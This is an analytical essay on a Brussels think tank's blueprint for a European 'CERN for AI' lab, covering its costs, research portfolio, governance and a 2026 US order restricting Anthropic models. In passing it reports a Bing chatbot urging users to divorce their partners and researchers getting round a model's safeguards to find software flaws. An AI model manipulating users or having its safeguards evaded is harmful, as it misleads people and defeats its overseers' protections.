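# The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for a European "CERN for AI"

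## Where the proposal came from and what it takes from CERN

The European "CERN for AI" is a proposal for a large public laboratory that would develop general-purpose AI, meaning models that can each handle many different tasks. It comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that advises governments on fast-moving technologies. The Centre set out the idea in two reports, the first in September 2024, when it was still called the International Center for Future Generations, and the second in early 2025. The proposal is named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Others have used the same name for quite different institutions.

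*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes that the lab pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up applications that benefit society. The Centre uses "trustworthy" to mean AI that is reliable, safe, secure, understandable and open to public accountability. The lab would gather its core researchers in one place, own its computing centres, and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would fund some programmes at universities and companies across Europe and run others in house, a few of them under tight security. Its member governments, including EU countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada, would control it.

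### From slogan to blueprint

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a CERN for AI in 2017, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In Europe, the idea's steadiest promoter was CLAIRE, a confederation of AI research laboratories. It wanted a network of research centres with "brand recognition" like CERN's, a phrase the blog entry *CLAIRE* quotes from the confederation's website. The press list on CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* page includes a June 2023 letter to the Financial Times whose headline called the comparison "just rhetoric".

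In March 2024 the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which advises the European Commission, proposed a "CERN for AI in Science". Later that year Andrea Renda of CEPS, another Brussels think tank, reviewed this plan, CLAIRE's "AI moonshot" and others in a paper. PubAffairs Bruxelles summarises it in *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. The costs of the proposals in circulation ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion, according to *CERN for AI*, the first of the Centre's two reports, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. Most of the proposals also included basic research into safe AI.

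Commission President Ursula von der Leyen brought the idea into official politics on 18 July 2024. In the political guidelines for her second term, she promised "a European AI Research Council where we can pool all of our resources", which would be "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The promise specified no budget, and the council could just as well have been a body that hands out grants. The Centre moved quickly to fill these gaps, publishing its first report on 4 September 2024, according to the date on the accompanying press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024). In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki criticised earlier plans for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. They wanted an institute that could produce its own world-leading models.

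The 2024 report listed nine features the lab should have, but it put off the questions of who would govern it and what kind of legal body it should be. Part of the answer came within days, when Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, published his report on European competitiveness. He warned that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad" and recommended that public research in Europe learn from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. An ARPA-style programme is a time-limited, high-risk research effort whose director has wide freedom to fund and coordinate outside teams. The EU's nearest equivalent, the Pathfinder scheme of its European Innovation Council, had €256 million for 2024, compared with DARPA's $4.1 billion.

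After five months of research, Petropoulos and colleagues published the second report, the blueprint, which builds on Draghi's suggestion. They say it came out a week after OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, their American data-centre venture, on 21 January 2025, so in late January. In *All sounds good except when you look*, Seifert thanked the Centre for working out how such a lab could function "in practical, mechanistic detail", and defended it against the Australian AI professor Toby Walsh in a dispute over whether a good idea needs academic credentials.

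The lab takes its comparison with CERN from von der Leyen and much of its internal organisation from Draghi, so the design is less like CERN than its name suggests.

### What CERN is

After the Second World War, no country in Western Europe could alone afford accelerators as large as those American physicists were building. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949. Eleven governments set up a provisional council in 1952, and CERN's founding treaty came into force in September 1954. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says the aim was to pool expertise and money for fundamental research, for the common good, on a scale beyond any one country's means.

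CERN is an intergovernmental organisation that belongs to its member states under its own treaty, separate from the EU. Those states pay nearly all of its budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Under the treaty, CERN must do only basic research, have "no concern with work for military requirements", and publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while physicists from universities all over the world design experiments, collect data and analyse it at their home institutions.

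### What the Centre borrows

The simplest idea the proposal takes from CERN is pooling money. Juijn and colleagues argue that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can pay, and that Europe has so far spread its money too thinly. They cite ALT-EDIC, a programme in which 16 EU countries train language models in their own languages on a total budget of under €100 million. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes a great many chips working closely together, so 16 small budgets cannot produce one, just as 16 small accelerators cannot replace a large one. In *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, Reddel and Pataki (2024) call CERN the precedent for this kind of cross-border investment. The comparison is a good one on this point, though the lab would cost roughly eight times as much per year as CERN.

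Juijn and colleagues also use CERN as proof that Europe can concentrate talent, writing that it "employs some 70% of all leading particle physicists globally". "Employs" is misleading, because CERN's own staff numbers fewer than 3,000, most of them engineers, technicians and administrators. The physicists, more than 10,000 of them, are mainly visitors paid by universities elsewhere. CERN put its machine in one place, whereas the Centre's plan would do nearly the opposite, with one hub for people and up to five separate sites for computers, because researchers can use a computer from a distance. There is a case for gathering researchers in one hub, but it rests on Silicon Valley, and CERN adds little to it. Juijn and colleagues argue that people and firms in Silicon Valley gain from being near one another, and that scattering AI researchers is wasteful when there are so few.

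The brain drain is a closer parallel. Petropoulos and colleagues recall that CERN's founders hoped to stop European scientists from leaving for America and to give a divided continent a shared project. They could not promise any particular discovery. The Centre sees the same outflow in AI. Juijn and colleagues report that Europe produces 12% of top-tier AI undergraduates, compared with 18% for the United States, but only 71% of the AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe stay to work there, and more than 13% go to America.

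The Centre also draws on the World Wide Web, which CERN developed in 1989 because physicists in different countries needed a way to share information. It takes the Web as evidence that generous public funding can pay off in ways nobody planned. Juijn and colleagues credit the Web with 2.9% of the world's GDP, although the McKinsey study they link to measured the internet as a whole. CERN gave the Web to the world free of charge in 1993, and the biggest companies that grew up on it are American. Juijn and colleagues regret that the benefits of such European contributions "largely accrued elsewhere". The Web is an excellent argument for public science, but it is rather weak evidence that public science will make Europe richer than its competitors. The Centre plans to license the lab's work and share the income among members to try to avoid the same outcome.

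Petropoulos and colleagues also take two smaller ideas from CERN's membership rules. They want tiers like CERN's full members, associate members and observers, so that more countries could join without access to the most sensitive work. They also admire CERN's stable funding, since countries that join commit to paying for at least seven years before they may withdraw.

### Where the design departs from CERN

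Beyond this the resemblance thins out. The table sets CERN beside the lab as Petropoulos and colleagues describe it.

| | CERN | The proposed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research in particle physics | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and applications for industry and public services |
| Who does the research | Mostly visiting teams from universities | Outside teams in ARPA-style programmes, and full-time teams in house |
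| Results | Open to all | Open where safe; otherwise under licence or through the lab's own servers |
| Secret work | None for military ends, by treaty | An upper security tier for sensitive research |
| Money | Almost all from member states | The EU, member states, companies, licence fees and rent from spare computing power |
| Legal form | Intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty | Joint Undertaking, a public-private research body under EU law |

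Most of these departures arise because the lab would produce models that companies would pay for and hostile states might steal, whereas CERN produces knowledge that nobody can sell. The legal form differs because Petropoulos and colleagues think a new treaty organisation would take too long to set up for a field that changes as fast as AI. Almost five years passed between de Broglie's proposal and the entry into force of CERN's treaty.

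### Does the comparison hold?

A major reason CERN attracts talent is that no company builds large colliders, so physicists who want to work with the most powerful one have to go to Geneva. AI researchers can work for rich companies instead. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than double what the proposed lab would spend in three years. Even with its full budget, the lab would be one of several large employers, and probably not the one with the most computing power or the highest salaries.

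Airbus may be a better precedent than CERN for a public project that has to compete with commercial rivals. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a proposal for an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker for which European governments pooled capital and talent in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. The proposed international public-private lab would train open-source base models and give them away as a kind of public utility. Airbus had a product to sell and a competitor to catch, so it fits the Centre's economic case better than CERN does. It fits the scientific case less well, because the builders of the first Airbus already knew how to make a safe aeroplane, whereas the Centre regards trustworthy AI as an unsolved research problem.

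The need for secrecy also weakens the comparison with CERN. A CERN member loses nothing when the laboratory publishes a measurement of the Higgs boson, because no one can turn it into a weapon or a product. Open publication also removes most reasons for members to quarrel over who gets what. An advance in AI for cybersecurity, however, can help attackers as well as defenders, and a trained model is worth stealing. Chatham House asks whether something like CERN could let countries tackle the challenges of AI governance through "depoliticized cooperation". The Centre expects politics to be involved. Petropoulos and colleagues want government representatives on the lab's board because AI is becoming a geopolitical matter, and they would rather governments exert influence openly than behind the scenes while the lab claims to be neutral.

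CERN's equipment also lasts much longer than the AI lab's would. The Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator that CERN switched on in 1959, still feeds particles into its newer machines. AI chips last about four years on average, according to the blueprint, so a seven-year commitment modeled on CERN's would end before the lab's second set of chips needed replacing. CERN's members paid for long-lived machines and then mostly for upkeep and upgrades, whereas the lab's members would have to pay close to the founding cost each time the chips were replaced.

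Problems like these led Wright to warn more generally, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* (2023), that the comparison with CERN helps convey the idea of a big new collaboration but may make people wrongly think they already know how to build one.

The Centre can fairly reply that it never meant to copy CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the lab's research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" of any existing model, and von der Leyen's sentence was about pooling resources. On this reading, the name stands for a decision to do one big project together, and everything else is open to redesign. The argument from cost still holds, because it needs only a project too expensive for one country. The arguments from talent and from the Web get less support. CERN attracted people with a machine that existed nowhere else and spread its inventions by giving them away, while the lab would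 attract people this way only in part and would give away its inventions only when it judged that safe. Some European researchers would prefer to stay closer to the original. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE) argue in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that CERN offers "a proven blueprint" and that its principles are as relevant as they were 70 years ago.

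### One name for many plans

If the name means little more than pooling, it can fit almost any plan, and it has been used for many different ones. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. This count comes second-hand from a comment, written with the AI model Claude, under the 2026 LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The comment sorts the plans into public counterweights to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, schemes to secure computing power for Europe, and joint projects to build frontier models. GCSP found the same confusion when it brought Marcus together with speakers from the Centre and the Simon Institute for a debate in Geneva. People who use the phrase disagree on whether they want a central facility, a network or just a shared fund, and on which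 countries belong in it.

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, has a very different version of the plan. He wants many countries and companies to merge their most advanced AI work into a single secure civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares AI development today to a world in which each building is made by one person without enough time or expertise, because the law forbids builders to team up or because they distrust each other's countries. The Centre wants an additional lab that gives Europe a place among the leading developers. A group of European governments could start that lab on its own, while Brundage's merger would need the consent of the United States, China and the companies themselves. Brundage is "not totally sure" that the merger is the right overall plan. He also commented on the Centre's blueprint.

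*A CERN for AI is a distraction* uses this gap as an objection. Its author would support a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause in development, but expects neither to happen. The politically realistic version is a new European lab, which the author expects to stay two or three generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. The essay argues that governments should instead agree on binding red lines for AI, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify them. Its stated main premise is that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. The Centre starts from the opposite premise. Juijn and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliable, that the leading companies mostly copy one another's methods, and that regulation alone cannot supply the missing science. If they are right, being behind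 on today's methods matters less, provided the lab spends its money on different ones.

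## What the lab would research, and what it would cost

The Centre gives three reasons for building the lab: the lack of a science of reliable AI, Europe's economy, and Europe's security.

The economic case for the lab is partly that it would help more companies adopt AI. Petropoulos and colleagues report that European companies lag 40% to 70% behind American ones in adoption, and they cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that current systems can already raise productivity by 25% on average. They argue that companies hold back because they lack AI they can trust, which a European lab would supply. Their only evidence for this last step is a Deloitte finding that organisations which trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it, and this does not show that anyone would trust a model more for being European. Juijn and colleagues make a simpler argument about dependence. They expect a few firms to take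 most of the market, and without a European alternative those firms could raise prices for the whole economy or stop selling to Europe. Apple and Meta were already withholding some AI products from the EU in 2024.

The security argument is partly about the same dependence. Juijn and colleagues expect that once operators build AI into the electricity grid, governments will question where the models came from, as they did with Huawei's equipment in 5G networks. They also want Europe to develop its own AI defences against cyberattacks and disinformation.

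Petropoulos and colleagues complain that companies racing one another cut corners on trustworthiness. Microsoft released its Bing search engine with an early version of GPT-4, which tried to persuade users to divorce their partners. OpenAI promised computing power to its team working on the safety of future systems but failed to deliver it. They add that OpenAI admits current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful AI.

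The proposed mission statement covers trustworthy AI and useful applications but does not mention security. Petropoulos and colleagues chose general-purpose AI as the lab's focus because general-purpose models now match or beat specialised ones at tasks like finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness. They would still allow specialised models where the benefits looked exceptional, as with AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

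### A portfolio of bets

Juijn and colleagues think the lab should run three to ten programmes at once, each on an approach that companies have neglected. They do not think Europe should try to beat American companies at their own methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of unpublished improvements to their algorithms. Any one of the lab's programmes could easily fail, but their failures would be less correlated than those of companies that copy each other.

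They consider it too early to choose the programmes, but they sketch four directions:

- Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 is their example.
- AI that is safe by design, with a mathematical proof that the system cannot act outside specified limits. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has put £59 million into this.
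- "Bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour is easier to predict.
- Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the patterns inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, found one such pattern and used it to make a version of Claude that steered every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

Two of these four examples come from leading AI companies, so those directions are already getting attention. The case for a public lab to pursue them must be that companies do too little of the work or share too little of it. Juijn and colleagues argue that further progress in interpretability needs a great deal of computing power, which universities lack.

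The blueprint divides the research into four areas. Foundational programmes, such as interpretability, would study how general-purpose models work and how to make them reliable. Scaling programmes would turn promising methods into large systems, such as a foundation model (a large model on which others can build) for sectors that need transparency and accountability. Applied programmes would produce market-ready tools, such as a system to balance a continent-wide grid running entirely on renewable power. Hardware programmes would design equipment, including tamper-resistant features in chips that help outsiders verify how owners use the chips. Work in each area is meant to support the others. For example, a new kind of algorithm may need a new kind of chip, and a materials model trained in a scaling programme might help make that chip.

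Each programme would have to serve the lab's mission, aim for a very large result and address something nobody else was likely to attempt. Petropoulos and colleagues want the potential benefits to be so large that the lab would be worth its cost even if only about 10% of the programmes met their goals. A portfolio of three to ten programmes is small for such a low success rate. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, ten programmes would all fail about 35% of the time, and three would all fail about 73% of the time. The lab would need 22 programmes for a 90% chance of at least one success. It could reach that number over the years, since each programme would last five to seven years and then be replaced, but its first members might wait a long time for a result.

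Petropoulos and colleagues also want at least 25% of spending on computing and staff to go to foundational work, because they fear that money would otherwise go to projects with quick results. On the 2024 budget, that share would be about 50,000 of the lab's 200,000 main processors and a little over €1 billion in staff costs over three years, far more than ARIA's £59 million. But the research meant to distinguish the lab from a commercial developer might still take up only a quarter of its spending on computing and staff.

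### The €31.5 billion estimate

Juijn and colleagues estimated the cost of a lab that could compete with leading companies on computing power by 2026. The largest item is Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. The last column of the table shows every line recalculated from their stated assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Stated (€bn) | Recalculated (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
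| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | 13 | 13.00 |
| Interconnect | 28% of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks | 5 | 5.59 |
| Buildings, cooling and on-site power | 470 MW at €14 million per MW | 6.5 | 6.58 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year for three years | 4.5 | 4.50 |
| Energy | 80% use, PUE of 1.25, €0.07 per kWh | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Other operations | Lump sum for three years | 1 | 1.00 |
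| Total | | 31.5 | 31.53 |

Two budget lines do not match their assumptions. Interconnect, the equipment that lets chips exchange data, works out higher than stated, at €5.6 billion, or €6.1 billion if the second markup applies on top of the first. Energy works out lower. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computers. At 80% use and a PUE of 1.25, the sites would draw 470 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 470 MW on average, or about 12.4 billion kWh over three years. At seven cents per kWh, that would cost less than €0.9 billion. The stated €1.5 billion implies a price of about 12 cents, which may be more realistic, since Juijn and colleagues list persistently high energy costs among Europe's problems. The two errors nearly cancel out in the total.

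These slips matter less than what the estimate includes and leaves out. It assumes all 3,000 staff and full electricity use from the first day. Hiring and construction would take time, so it probably overstates running costs in the early years. But it leaves out grants to outside teams. The blueprint kept the 2024 price even though it added ARPA-style programmes, which depend on such grants. Unless the money came out of the staff budget, grants at even half of DARPA's yearly budget would, within three years, use up the €3.5 billion between the estimate and the top of the Centre's range.

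Reddel and Pataki compare the cost to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund, but the comparison covers only the lab's first three years. A rough calculation, not the Centre's own, gives an idea of the cost in later years. If the chips and interconnect lasted four years, replacing them at the original price would cost €18.6 billion each time, or €4.65 billion a year. Staff would add €1.5 billion a year, other operations €0.33 billion and energy €0.29 billion. The total would be about €6.8 billion a year, excluding grants and building repairs, or €27 billion over each four-year cycle, which is not much less than the cost of founding the lab.

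### Why so few computing sites

Juijn and colleagues want to house the chips on between one and five campuses. When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly exchange results, and long distances between them slow the training. The team expects pressure to spread the chips across all participating countries, because each government would like a data centre and enough clean electricity is hard to find in one place. The campuses would need plenty of land, fast connections and a steady source of clean power, such as a hydroelectric or nuclear plant.

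If the lab had five campuses, each would have 40,000 superchips. In September 2024, Juijn and colleagues thought this enough to train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing. By early 2025, according to the blueprint, OpenAI and others were building single clusters of more than 100,000 of the same chips. The lab would have had to link several campuses to match one such cluster, so the low end of the range now looks like the better choice, even if governments would be harder to persuade. Large training runs would also compete with the rest of the portfolio. If each run used 40,000 superchips, the lab could do five at a time, but only by leaving none for its other programmes.

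### Could the lab catch up?

One objection is that the lab would trail the leading companies however much Europe spent, and the Centre's own figures support this. In 2024 Google had already ordered 400,000 GB200 superchips, twice the lab's planned total, as well as millions of chips of its own design. OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a five-gigawatt site, with more than ten times the power capacity of all the lab's campuses combined. The lab's 200,000 superchips were meant to make it competitive by 2026, and a lab that started now would need more.

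Falling costs help a latecomer, but only to a point. Juijn and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, was 100 to 200 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and seemed to perform about as well. A lab could therefore match the previous year's models for a small fraction of what their developers paid. But they add that OpenAI had to build the larger model before it could make GPT-4o mini.

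Petropoulos and colleagues answer this "defeatism" by pointing to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built very strong models with relatively few resources. They argue that newcomers have an opening because progress now depends less on having models imitate human data and more on newer methods. These include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and giving models more computing time to work through a question. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the richest company must win, but it weakens the case for spending €30 billion. The 2024 report argued nearly the opposite, that a large investment is the cautious choice because a small one would produce inferior models that nobody uses. Its graph of investment against returns uses made-up numbers, so it doesn't show how much investment would be enough.

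The portfolio is the better reply to the catch-up objection. A lab that works on different methods does not have to outdo its competitors on the current ones, and the blueprint asks only that it be able to advance the most advanced systems "one day". But Juijn and colleagues also say that any successful method will probably need a great deal of computing power before it yields a competitive model. If the lab found a more trustworthy kind of AI and published it, companies with far more chips could scale it up first. That would be very good for safety, because the most widely used models would become more reliable, but Europe could miss out on much of the economic benefit, as it did with the World Wide Web. The catch-up objection is therefore strong against the economic case for the lab and rather weak against the scientific one.

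### One more competitor

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI object to the lab for a different reason. They argue that the leading developers are already in a race, and that another well-funded entrant would give each of them one more rival to fear. They would rather have red lines and an inspectorate, and they point out that governments often agree on the principle first and work out the details later. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer came before the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed controls, and the EU passed its AI Act before settling all the technical thresholds.

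Juijn and colleagues are open to this objection because they blame the race for the companies' carelessness but urge Europe to hurry, warning that this may be its last chance to catch up. It would also be hard to stop some of the proposed research from contributing to the race. A programme to make models reason more reliably would reduce their mistakes but also make them more capable, and competitors could use the results.

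Still, a lab too far behind to matter commercially would not speed up the leaders much, so critics cannot fully maintain both objections. An inspectorate would also need some of what the lab would produce. Inspectors would have to measure dangerous capabilities to enforce a limit on them, and monitor chips to check who is training what. Interpretability research and verification features in hardware would help them directly, but large training runs for commercial models would not. The argument about the race is most convincing when applied to those runs. A reader who accepts that argument has reason to want a smaller lab that devotes much more than 25% to foundational work.

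### If good models are free

Companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough chips can then run, study and adapt the model. If such open-weight models are good enough, Europe may not need to train its own.

If open models keep up with the best closed ones, Juijn and colleagues see less sense in training everything from scratch. The lab should then build applications on the open models, improve their safety and capabilities, and keep looking for new approaches. If open models become dangerous enough that governments restrict their release, for instance because they can help design biological weapons, the lab would have to develop closed models itself. It could also do both, using open models for most work and closed ones for the most sensitive. Planning for these cases is sensible, but the blueprint does not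 adjust the price for them. A lab that mostly studied and improved other people's models could probably manage with far fewer than 200,000 superchips.

The choice also depends on how close open models are to the best closed ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence. After Amazon researchers got round the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and used it to find software flaws, the company ran tests in which Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the breach was minor, and it describes the task as routine security work, well short of what its best model could do. The result therefore shows that Kimi was good enough for an ordinary professional task, but it doesn't show that Kimi had caught up with the best closed models.

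Open weights do not remove every kind of dependence, because a developer can still keep its next model closed or change the terms. Juijn and colleagues mention that Meta restricted the licence of its Llama 3.1 model in the EU. But nobody can remotely switch off a model that a European company has already downloaded, which became important in June 2026.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for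 everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first American export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

The Commission responded that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that it was examining the consequences for European users, Euronews (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

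The interruption was short for most Europeans. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing wider access for its American and foreign partners with the government. American customers had also lost both models, and Anthropic's other models had stayed available throughout. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

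Juijn and colleagues warned in 2024 that the EU could lose all access to foreign models. The order falls well short of that, but it shows that an American government can cut off access within hours. It is less clear whether the lab would protect Europe. In June, a European model a generation or two behind would have been little use, because customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. Such a model would be valuable if Washington cut off the older models too, but so would open-weight models, which Europe would not have to pay to develop.

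The lab would also run on American chips. Juijn and colleagues reject renting computing power from foreign cloud companies because it would leave Europe dependent. Owning the chips is safer, since they would keep working if relations with the United States worsened. But the lab would have to replace them when they wore out, and the United States restricted exports of chips long before it restricted exports of models.

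The Decoder reports that European experts called the shutdown a wake-up call but disagreed on how to respond. It also notes that Europe lacks large data centres and the power generation to run them. About four-fifths of the lab's founding budget would be spent on chips, interconnect and buildings, which could be used to run a downloaded Chinese model as easily as one the lab had trained itself.

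## How the lab would be run, overseen and secured

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest cyber defence as one of the lab's applied programmes. A researcher might, for example, want the lab to build an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in the software of hospitals and power companies. Such a project would pass through most parts of the proposed organisation.

### From proposal to release

A researcher would answer an open call or propose work in an area the lab had already chosen. A successful applicant would become a Programme Director on probation, and the lab's Director of Research would appoint a panel of independent experts to help. They would have three months to work out a strategy, budget, measures of success and dates for checking progress. The Programme Director would then defend the plan, and the panel would advise the leadership on whether to go ahead.

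This trial period, an idea taken from Britain's ARIA, puts most of the scrutiny at the start, so that an approved Programme Director can award grants, set challenges and choose partners with little further interference. The panel would stay on to evaluate the programme on the agreed dates.

After approval, the leadership would place the programme in one of two security tiers. Because the tool could also help attackers, this programme would almost certainly go into the upper tier. It would have a full-time team inside the lab, a security liaison and very few outside partners. After five to seven years, the team would start putting its results to use, usually by publishing them or licensing them to companies.

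The leadership would choose the tier only after the three-month trial, when a panel of outsiders would already know the idea in detail. This is a problem for sensitive work, but the lab could avoid it by giving each application a provisional tier on arrival. The length of the programme is also a problem for cyber defence, because attackers would get several generations of new AI models before the team finished. It would make sense to release working parts of the tool at the checkpoints.

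### Two ways of doing research

Petropoulos and colleagues start from ARPA because of its record, which includes GPS and the computer network that preceded the internet. ARPA-style programmes avoid hiring full-time researchers so that a director can draw on the best people for each problem, wherever they work. A focused research organisation (FRO) instead hires a full-time team for a single problem. The lab would use both methods.

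The lab would use in-house teams partly for secrecy and partly because some work needs people to collaborate closely for a long time, such as scaling up a large model or combining the ideas of many outside teams into one system. Sensitive programmes would almost always have an in-house team, but a programme with no need for secrecy could also have one if its work required it.

The arrangement is also politically useful because governments will want some of the money spent at home. Grants to outside teams can go to many countries while the secret work stays in one well-chosen place.

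European versions of ARPA have much less evidence behind them than the original. Petropoulos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that it was too soon to judge either ARIA or SPRIND, its German counterpart, by results. ARIA dates from 2023. SPRIND is four years older, but it worked under ordinary bureaucratic rules until a German law freed it in December 2023. If their programmes took as long as the lab's would, the earliest would end in about 2028. DARPA's own performance later declined substantially, which the blueprint blames on added bureaucracy.

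Each Programme Director would focus on one field, so programmes could easily lose touch with one another and with potential users of their results. The lab would therefore employ "systems engineers", technically trained staff who follow all the programmes and look for practical uses. For example, a researcher may hesitate to develop an algorithm that needs a new kind of chip, while chip designers see no reason to make the chip until the algorithm exists. A systems engineer could persuade both to start at the same time. The idea for the role comes from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

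According to the blueprint, DARPA spent 7–9% of its research budget on systems engineers in 2017. The same share of the lab's planned 3,000 staff would be 210 to 270 people. This is only a loose guide, because the DARPA figure comes from an article about "systems engineering and technical assistance", which is mostly done by contractors who help programme managers, whereas Bell Labs' systems engineers looked for problems worth solving.

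### Who would decide what

The blueprint divides power as follows.

| Body | Who sits on it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per member country, and possibly one from the European Commission | Appoints and replaces the Executive Director, sets membership terms, approves major decisions on scaling up and releasing models |
| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts | Audits strategic matters, advises on the choice of programmes, drafts the Responsible Governance Plan |
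| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent experts | Advises on scaling up and releasing models, helps write the Safety and Security Framework and audits how the lab applies it |
| Executive Director | One person | Appoints, dismisses and can overrule the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations |

Companies could advise but not vote. The governments would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues take this arrangement from the European Space Agency (ESA). Programme Directors would report directly to the leadership, which could not add layers of management without the governments' permission.

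Votes on the Member Representative Board would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The blueprint doesn't specify the weights or the threshold. If, for example, 30 countries joined, with half the votes split equally and half allocated by contribution, a country that paid 20% of the national contributions would have about 12% of the votes. Three such countries would together have 35%, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The blueprint also proposes that the Commission break ties, which would matter only for lesser decisions because a tied vote falls short of a supermajority.

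Members who pay more may use their blocking power to bargain for work in their own countries. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with a strong say over programme funding might favour their own industries, so they would not let the board choose programmes. But the board would appoint the Executive Director, who would appoint the Director of Research, so a large contributor could still have influence. ESA is not a reassuring model, because governments insisted that it place contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays, and it has long done so. The lab could expect the same demand, especially after telling governments that its outside grants would let more countries benefit.

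A more basic weakness is that the board would operate "without formal external oversight". If the member governments agreed to drop the lab's mission, for instance to turn it towards weapons, no one inside could stop them. Voters could at least find out, because the Mission Alignment Board could publish parts of its audits, and the lab would protect whistleblowers and disclose what its models can do, including models still in training. However, the governments would choose the Mission Alignment Board's first members and approve every successor. EU law would probably bring some outside control. The European Court of Auditors already reports on bodies of the legal type proposed for the lab, and models released in Europe would fall under the EU's AI Act, but neither check would cover a change of mission.

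Some of the checks inside the lab also overlap. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules, share responsibility with the Director of Security for daily compliance, and then audit its own work. The Executive Director could dismiss the Director of Security, who could therefore risk losing the job by trying to delay a prestigious release. Two small changes would fix most of these problems: giving the audit to the Mission Alignment Board, and requiring the governments' consent before anyone dismissed the Director of Security.

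### Who should lead it

The Executive Director would have so much power that the choice of person matters a great deal. Petropoulos and colleagues want internationally recognised founders. Juijn and colleagues say the head of infrastructure will probably have to come from a large technology company, because few people elsewhere have built computing clusters of this size.

Seifert's dispute with Toby Walsh bears on this choice. Seifert takes Walsh to be dismissing the Centre's proposal because its authors lack academic standing, and answers with a history of CERN. In Seifert's account, de Broglie, who usually gets the credit for starting CERN, did little beyond lending his name, and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did most of the work. Amaldi worked out what an accelerator would need, toured Europe to win over governments and scientists, and served as the organisation's only General Secretary.

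Seifert labels the piece "~propaganda" and says it rests on about 20 hours of research, so it is not a settled history. The story is also weaker evidence about credentials than Seifert wants, because Amaldi's were about as strong as a physicist's could be. He had worked in Enrico Fermi's group in Rome on the discovery of slow neutrons and was the leading figure in Italian physics after the war. The story is better evidence that a new laboratory needs a tireless organiser as well as a famous name. Readers can check the blueprint's arguments without knowing what degrees its writers hold.

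### Rules with triggers

The lab would have two sets of rules that tighten as AI improves. One, the Safety and Security Framework, would set precautions for each model according to its abilities. If a model passed a set level of skill in synthetic biology, for instance, the lab might have to monitor its use more closely and protect it better against theft. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the framework build on similar voluntary policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

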